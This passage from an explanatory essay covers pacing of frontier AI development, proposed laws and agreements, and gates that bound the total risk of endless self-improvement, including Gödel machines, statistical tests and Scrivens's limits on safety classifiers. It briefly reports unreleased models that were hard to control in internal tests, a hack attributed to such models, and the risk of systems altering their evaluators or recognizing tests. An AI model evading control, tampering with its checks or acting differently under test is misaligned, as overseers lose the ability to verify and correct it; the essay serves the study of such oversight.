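The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model during each wait, and Gould and Bostock note that that model is only slightly behind. The wait could still give people time for corrections. In the earlier example, each generation needed 20 corrections and people could make 10 a month, so they could make nearly all of them in a 60-day wait but fewer than five in a 14-day wait.

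Critics wanted Anthropic to slow down much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85 km/h when it needs to stop the car.

Amodei considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he thinks it's possible to build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. He also thinks competition can improve safety. When new employees choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This may well spread good practices,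 but a company can adopt them and still build new models. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field.

A commenter on LessWrong wondered whether outsiders could tell a real delay from an ordinary gap between training runs. To do so, they would need access to a company's internal work. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, which might let them check.

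### Models that stay inside the company

Developers could also respond to danger by keeping their strongest models to themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. According to the sources, these models are far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies have found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Employees are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

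Customers can't misuse a model that stays internal, but it can still help build its successor, and it can do harm without a public release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A company that withheld its best models would lose some revenue, which might slow its research. But it could sell products made with those models instead of access to the models themselves. A ban that covered only public releases could even strengthen the incentive to build new models, because an internal model would give its owner an advantage that competitors couldn't buy.

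### What would a law or agreement have to cover?

The players in Conitzer's game can't safely stop alone, but they could stop together. With r = ¾, starting is worth ¼ more to a player than holding back. A law or treaty could remove that advantage by imposing an expected penalty above ¼. If inspectors caught half of all violations, a penalty above ½ would be enough. In a Stag Hunt, inspectors might only need to show each player that the other was holding back.

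*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on capability limits and to require safeguards before each step up. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Pachocki, the chief scientist, would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower values are better.

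Anthropic's chief scientific officer, Jared Kaplan, doubts that perplexity is a good basis for a limit. According to Newsroom America, he objects that perplexity doesn't track the full range of a model's abilities, that companies could game it, and that they might shift their effort to later stages of training. Anthropic prefers to use several measures at once.

A limit on capability wouldn't end the sequence, even if capability could be measured perfectly, because companies would still want cheaper or more specialized models, as they would if capability plateaued. If companies could raise the limit whenever they had suitable safeguards, models would also keep becoming more capable. An agreement would end the sequence only if it also banned new models that were no more capable than existing ones.

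Amodei has proposed a US law that would cover internal models as well as public ones. Lifland quotes him as wanting the government to be able to block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable. The law would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait. Lifland supports these powers but would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. The cap would have to keep falling to stay as strict, because better software would let the same chips do more. If efficiency doubled every year, they could do about 1,000 times as much after a decade.

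A US law might also just move the development of new models abroad. Lifland thinks people need many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, and the US lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but without a pause, and he would keep the controls on chip exports. The US has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help in a crisis but wouldn't limit what either country builds.

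An agreement to end the sequence would need to include every country that could train a frontier model. It would also have to cover secret military projects and updates that turned an existing model into something substantially new. Models that anyone can download would be especially hard to control, because people could keep modifying their own copies after companies stopped making new ones.

*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by AI company employees, says the world doesn't yet have the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI development across the industry. It asks the US government to support an international effort to create them. If governments used those tools only to slow development, people would have more time to correct each generation, but the sequence would still have no end.

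## Can endless improvement have a finite total risk?

An endless sequence of improvements can have a finite total risk if the risk of each step shrinks fast enough. To enforce this, researchers have designed gates, which are procedures that accept or reject a proposed change to a system before it takes effect. A gate can easily keep the total risk low by rejecting every change, but doing so while still accepting improvements is much harder.

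### Changes that need a proof

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. According to *2006* (2007), a survey of AI's history and prospects, the program starts with axioms describing its hardware, its own code and any available information about its environment, along with any utility function its user chooses. It also has a proof searcher, which works through pairs of proofs and programs until a proof shows that switching to the paired program would increase utility.

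The proof must also show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for another rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore calls each accepted rewrite globally optimal. The machine may delete its proof searcher if it can prove that this would help.

If the axioms are true, every accepted rewrite is an improvement and the total risk is zero, however many rewrites there are. A false axiom would undermine all the proofs at once, as with the proof-based agents discussed earlier. The machine may also never find a proof. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) answers that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans won't find one either. That doesn't help developers of neural networks much, because they routinely make useful changes that nobody can prove useful. They try a change, measure the result and keep the change if the result looks better.

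### An allowance for mistakes

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test. They have since revised the paper, and the account here follows the revision. The developers first choose d, the total probability they will accept of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement. Each attempt then goes as follows:

1. The system proposes changes and may try them out on development data.
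2. It selects one candidate. The developers fix the candidate, the current version, the scoring method and the test.
3. They reserve a share of d for this attempt before seeing any results.
4. The candidate and the current version do the same fresh tasks. The candidate replaces the current version only if the evidence is strong enough for the reserved share.
5. The share is spent whether or not the candidate passes.

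Failed attempts have to count toward the total risk because a bad candidate could otherwise be resubmitted until it passed by chance. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a checker that wrongly accepts a bad candidate a quarter of the time. If the candidate is checked three times independently, the chance that it passes at least once is 37/64, or about 58%.

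The candidate also has to be better than the current version, not just about as good. Wu and colleagues credit Jean Feng and colleagues with studying what happens in medical software without this requirement, a problem known as bio-creep. If each change may lower a score between 0 and 1 by up to 0.01, fifty changes could lower it by 0.5.

Attempt k gets the share d/[k(k + 1)]. If d is 5%, the first three attempts get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and attempt 1,000 gets about 0.000005%. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most terms cancel when the shares are added, and the first n shares total d × [1 − 1/(n + 1)]. As n grows, this total approaches d but never reaches it.

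The proof that the total risk stays below d is short. Let Fₖ be the event that attempt k adopts a candidate that isn't an improvement. A valid test ensures that the probability of Fₖ is at most d/[k(k + 1)]. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. Therefore

P(F₁ or F₂ or F₃ or …) ≤ d/2 + d/6 + d/12 + … = d

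Each candidate can depend on everything that happened before, as long as its own test is valid given that history. If the scoring method stays the same and d is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the system's true score never falls. By contrast, if 40 useless candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be an 87% chance that at least one passed.

One of the tests in the paper works like a gambler who starts with $1 and, on each task, bets a fixed fraction of the money that the candidate will beat the current version. If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $M is at most 1/M. The candidate passes if the gambler reaches $40 on the first attempt, or $2,200 on the tenth. Developers can check the results as often as they like during this test. With a simpler test, they would have to fix the number of tasks in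 advance, because checking repeatedly and stopping at a lucky moment would raise the error rate.

### Two thousand runs

Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a program that estimates the areas under 36 curves by dividing each into intervals. The program has seven settings, from 8 to 64 intervals, and its score is the percentage of curves it estimates to within a given tolerance. They did 2,000 runs for each policy and tolerance. Each run started at 16 intervals and included 40 proposed changes of setting.

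| Tolerance | Policy | Runs with a non-improving change | Final score | Comparisons per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Separate 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Shrinking shares of a 5% total | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Screening alone | 0% | 60.96% | 320 |
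| 0.0001 | Separate 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 60.96% | 859 |
| 0.0001 | Shrinking shares of a 5% total | 0% | 60.96% | 1,021 |
| 0.0001 | Reject everything | 0% | 33.33% | 0 |

Screening compared the two versions on eight tasks and adopted the candidate if it did better. In 76.5% of runs at the looser tolerance, it adopted at least one change that made the program worse. Yet the average final score was less than two points below that of the strict gate, which needed nearly nine times as many comparisons. At the tighter tolerance, the extra testing gained nothing. At both tolerances, testing each candidate separately at 5% worked as well as the shrinking shares and required less testing. The experiment is therefore good evidence for confirming changes on fresh tasks but doesn't show any benefit from a shared allowance.

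A second set of simulations included many candidates with no effect. The gate with shrinking shares accepted non-improving changes in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for separate tests. Almost all the extra errors under separate tests were changes with no effect. The gate with shrinking shares also rejected more good candidates. When most of the available gains were small, it adopted about 0.3 improvements per run, compared with 1.3 for separate tests.

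In the one experiment with a neural network, the candidates were versions of an image classifier trained at different speeds. On 25,000 randomly drawn images, the first candidate was right and the current version wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the candidate passed. The second candidate had looked slightly better in development, but in the confirmation test it won 401 times and lost 405, so the developers kept the current version. These two attempts used up two-thirds of a risk allowance meant to cover an endless series of attempts. The revised paper no longer counts some improvements from the earlier experiments as certified, because the published bounds didn't support them.

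### The price of evidence

How much testing does a genuine improvement need before it passes? Wu and colleagues give a number of paired observations that is enough for the simpler test, where one observation compares the two versions on one task:

n > (2/g²) × (√ln(1/a) + √ln(1/b))²

Here g is the true gain on a score between 0 and 1, a is the attempt's share of the allowance, and b is the acceptable chance of rejecting the improvement by mistake. Suppose d is 5%, and developers want a real improvement to pass 90% of the time, so b is 0.1. The table compares a gain that is always 0.05 with one that shrinks to 0.05/k by attempt k.

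| Attempt | Share of the allowance | Observations if the gain is 0.05 | Observations if the gain is 0.05/k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5% | 9,460 | 9,460 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 14,700 | 1.5 million |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 20,100 | 201 million |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 25,250 | 25 billion |

Keeping the total risk finite requires fairly little extra testing. Each attempt's share of the risk falls by a factor of 500,000 between the first attempt and the thousandth, but the number of observations needed less than triples because it depends on the logarithm of that share. Detecting smaller gains adds far more testing, since halving the gain quadruples the number of observations. Other tests may need fewer observations than this formula suggests.

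Gains must eventually shrink if the score has a maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, a system can gain 0.05 at most 20 times. If it improves 1,000 times, the average gain is at most 0.001, and confirming a gain of that size takes about 24 million observations, even with the first attempt's share of the total risk.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that better statistics can't remove this problem completely. The paper studies agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools while the language model inside stays the same. If u is the gap between the agent's score and the maximum, then in the worst case any test needs an expected number of runs that grows at least in proportion to 1/u. For one constructed family of cases, the paper describes a method that works if the number of tasks and the number of runs on each task both grow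 roughly as 1/u², which makes the total number of runs grow roughly as 1/u⁴.

The same paper shows that when errors stay within a total allowance, the guaranteed gains from successive changes add up. But strict tests can miss most of the available gains. In one experiment, an agent produced 288 modifications for solving data-science programming problems. Only two passed the original test, which used 48 problems. On separate problems, about a third of the 288 modifications appeared to meet the target for improvement, although the estimates were rough. Further runs of one rejected modification confirmed that it was an improvement.

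A badly chosen rule can also stop improvement early. One rule from the paper limits how much a candidate's results may change on tasks the agent already does well, and counts the whole permitted change as a possible loss. If tasks are pass-or-fail and the permitted change is 0.05, no candidate can pass this rule once the failure rate drops to about 4.8%, even with perfect measurements. A second rule, based on measurements of each candidate's actual losses, avoids this limit.

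Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, built a larger system around Wu and colleagues' gate but left it out of the live software-engineering version because the gate took too long to run.

### Why approvals can run out

A finite total risk spread over endless tests may allow only a finite number of changes. Suppose each test uses at most 10 observations, each a win or a loss. No sequence of results can be more than 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable for a better candidate, however good, as for one exactly as good as the current version. So if an equally good candidate passes with probability a, a better one passes with probability at most 1,024a.

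Adding this up over an endless sequence of attempts gives at most 1,024 × 5%, or about 51, expected acceptances. Since this number is finite, the probability of infinitely many acceptances is zero. Wu and colleagues prove this for any test where the strength of the evidence has a fixed upper limit and the shares have a finite sum.

The result doesn't predict when improvement will stop. With 512 observations per test, the upper limit on the expected number of acceptances is about 10¹⁵³, which is too large to be useful for planning. But the chance of passing can become small much sooner. In the simulations with at most 512 observations, a candidate with a true gain of 0.10 had a 24% chance of passing the confirmation test on the first attempt, 4.6% on the tenth and 1% on the fortieth. Even with the best possible test, its chance would have been only 15% on the tenth attempt and 4% on the fortieth.

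Developers can avoid the limit by collecting more evidence as the sequence goes on. They can't just start again with a new risk allowance, because the original guarantee covers only the original total.

If they do run out, the system stops changing, but this isn't the stability people want, because the last accepted version stays in use with whatever faults it has. Any correction would also have to pass the same gate, and a small but valuable one might never get through. Known faults could then remain, as they did in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

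### Telling safe changes from unsafe ones

Wu and colleagues ask whether a change is an improvement. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether it is safe, and sets two conditions for endless improvement. Let uₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and sₙ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Then

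u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + … must be finite, and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + … must be infinite.

The first condition limits the risk, and the second rules out a gate that eventually rejects everything. One passage in the paper says the first condition makes the system "almost surely safe", which is too strong. From the earlier product of survival probabilities, a finite sum gives a positive chance of never accepting an unsafe change, provided no single uₙ is 1. The paper's introduction states this correctly. The number of unsafe acceptances is finite with probability one, but a single one could be catastrophic.

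Scrivens proves that many gates can't meet both conditions. The theorem covers classifiers, which look at some features of a proposed change and label it safe or unsafe. It assumes that the features of safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that no set of features belongs only to safe ones. The two probabilities are then linked:

sₙ ≤ C × uₙᵝ

where C is a constant and β is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the features reduce to a single safety score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart. The best possible classifier can accept 9.2% of safe changes if it accepts 1% of unsafe ones. If it may accept only 0.01% of unsafe changes, it can accept only 0.33% of safe ones.

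Suppose uₙ shrinks as 1/nᵖ with p > 1, which Scrivens calls a power-law schedule. If the overlap is regular enough, β can be close enough to 1 that pβ > 1, and then the sₙ have a finite sum. For example, if p = 2 and β = ⅔, sₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(4/3). When the sum is finite, so is the expected number of safe changes that pass, and improvement eventually stops.

Schedules that shrink more slowly but still have a finite sum, such as 1/(n ln² n), are an exception. With a schedule of this type, such as Sengupta's, an ideal classifier can in principle meet both conditions. This requires evidence of unlimited strength, which bell curves allow because a few changes have scores that are overwhelmingly more common among safe changes than unsafe ones. If the strength of the evidence has a fixed limit, Wu and colleagues' argument applies to every schedule with a finite sum.

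Even when the exception works, progress may be very slow. For a million proposed changes and a total of 1 for the uₙ, Scrivens calculates that the best classifier would accept about 87 safe changes in the bell-curve example. A gate that proved changes safe would accept about 500,000. The difference is striking, but these numbers need some care:

- The 87 and the 500,000 assume that all the proposed changes are safe, while the risk total assumes that all are unsafe. With a total of 1 spread evenly over a million unsafe changes, the chance of accepting at least one is 63%, so this isn't a cautious budget.
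- The 500,000 assumes that half of the changes are small enough for the proof to cover. In the experiments of Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, the proof-based gate accepted none of the changes when they were as large as those the classifiers had judged.
- The classifier gets only one look at each change. If the overlap came from measurement noise, and developers could average 23 independent measurements, the best classifier would also accept about half of the safe changes. More measurements wouldn't help if some unsafe changes really had the same features as safe ones.

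The second paper also reports that 18 classifiers failed to meet the conditions on a small robot controller, including one that labelled all its training examples correctly. The classifiers ran at ordinary settings, where the chance of accepting an unsafe change didn't shrink over time. This shows that ordinary classifiers let many unsafe changes through, but it doesn't directly test a classifier whose chance of accepting one shrinks over time.

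### Proving that nearby models are safe

Scrivens's alternative starts from a version known to be safe and proves that all sufficiently similar versions are safe too. Suppose a robot arm never comes closer than m to an obstacle, and that changing its controller's parameters by a distance x moves the arm's path by at most Lx, where L is a Lipschitz constant. Then every controller within m/L of the original avoids the obstacles, so the gate only has to check that a new controller is within that distance.

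This gate also gives yes-or-no answers, but the theorem does not apply to it because the ball contains no unsafe controllers, which breaks the assumption of overlap. The advantage comes from knowing this about the ball, and labeling a gate a verifier without such knowledge would not improve it.

Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by changing 147,456 added parameters and none of the original 124 million. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, the measure of text prediction described earlier, stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3. All 50 random changes inside the ball met this condition, while 8 of 100 outside it did not. The gate accepted an estimated 35% of safe changes.

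This is weak evidence for alignment. A model can predict text well and still deceive people or help them build weapons. Fifty successes are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%, at 95% confidence. The result is a proof only if the Lipschitz constant is correct, and Scrivens estimated it by trying changes in 100 random directions and multiplying by five for safety. A formula in the same paper gives a mathematical limit on the constant instead of an estimate, but for a model of GPT-2's size the resulting ball has room for only three or four training steps.

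Developers could go further by moving to the edge of the ball, running a full safety check there and drawing a new ball around the new version. Scrivens did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion parameters. Over 200 training steps, the model moved 234 times the radius of one ball. Scrivens ran 42 full checks of ten prompts each and detected no violations. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts per check, 20 of 49 full checks failed, and the final model didn't pass.

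Each new ball depends on the full check being right, so an endless chain of balls needs endless reliable checks, and their errors can add up just as the original risks can. Progress can also stall. In a simulation of a robot arm avoiding obstacles, the balls' radius shrank from 0.084 to 0.005 over ten balls as the arm's path moved closer to the obstacles, and the last five balls brought almost no improvement. In one of five runs, the gate accepted six unsafe changes out of 400 because the estimated constant was not a reliable limit.

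### Does the guarantee survive a new model?

All these guarantees assume that the objective stays fixed, that the system can't alter its evaluator, and that the tests remain valid after every change. Wu and colleagues state the second assumption explicitly, requiring that the test data, the scoring code and the record of how much allowance is left be outside the system's reach. Lu adds that anyone who replaces the checker must show that the new one is reliable too.

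The experiments stay within these limits. Cai and colleagues keep the language model fixed, as does Sengupta. Wu and colleagues adjust one small program and one image classifier, and Scrivens makes small changes to existing models. A new generation of a frontier model has new parameters and usually new abilities, so it will lie far outside any ball around its predecessor. Developers can still compare the two with a statistical test, but each of the assumptions becomes harder to defend.

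Developers may have to change the objective because the old tests become too easy. In METR's study of Anthropic, for example, scores on several benchmarks were close to the maximum. Suppose developers switch to a harder test after ten generations. Even if scores on the first test never fell while they used it and scores on the second are rising, something that only the first test measured may have declined since the switch.

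The evaluator may also change. If developers use their latest AI model to grade answers or write tests, each generation affects how they judge the next. Sengupta points out that most statistical guarantees assume that the learning system doesn't influence its data or evaluators. The guarantees may still hold when it does, but nobody has proved this, and Sengupta treats the safety of the combined system as an open question. The proposed gate responds to uncertainty by rejecting changes, possibly forever.

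Finally, test results may not carry over to real use, especially if a model can recognize a test. Lu allows for this by subtracting the largest plausible mismatch from the measured gain. If the measured gain is 0.05 and the mismatch could be up to 0.03, developers can count on a gain of only 0.02, and the first attempt needs about 59,000 observations instead of 9,460. If the mismatch could be 0.05 or more, no amount of testing is enough. The justification for the mismatch allowance also has to come from outside the test results.

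Even a valid test of average performance gives little information about the risk of rare disasters. A new model could score higher on ordinary tasks and still have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with each use. Developers would need about three million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance was no higher than one in a million, and they can't safely run trials in which a real catastrophe is possible. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses.

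The total risk therefore also includes the chance that the assumptions behind the tests are false, which the allowance doesn't cover. Suppose the allowance is 5%, but each new generation also brings an independent 1% chance that its evaluator is seriously wrong. After six generations, the chance that at least one evaluator has been seriously wrong exceeds 5%. The chance per generation would have to keep shrinking for the total to stay small, and none of these papers offers a way to measure it.
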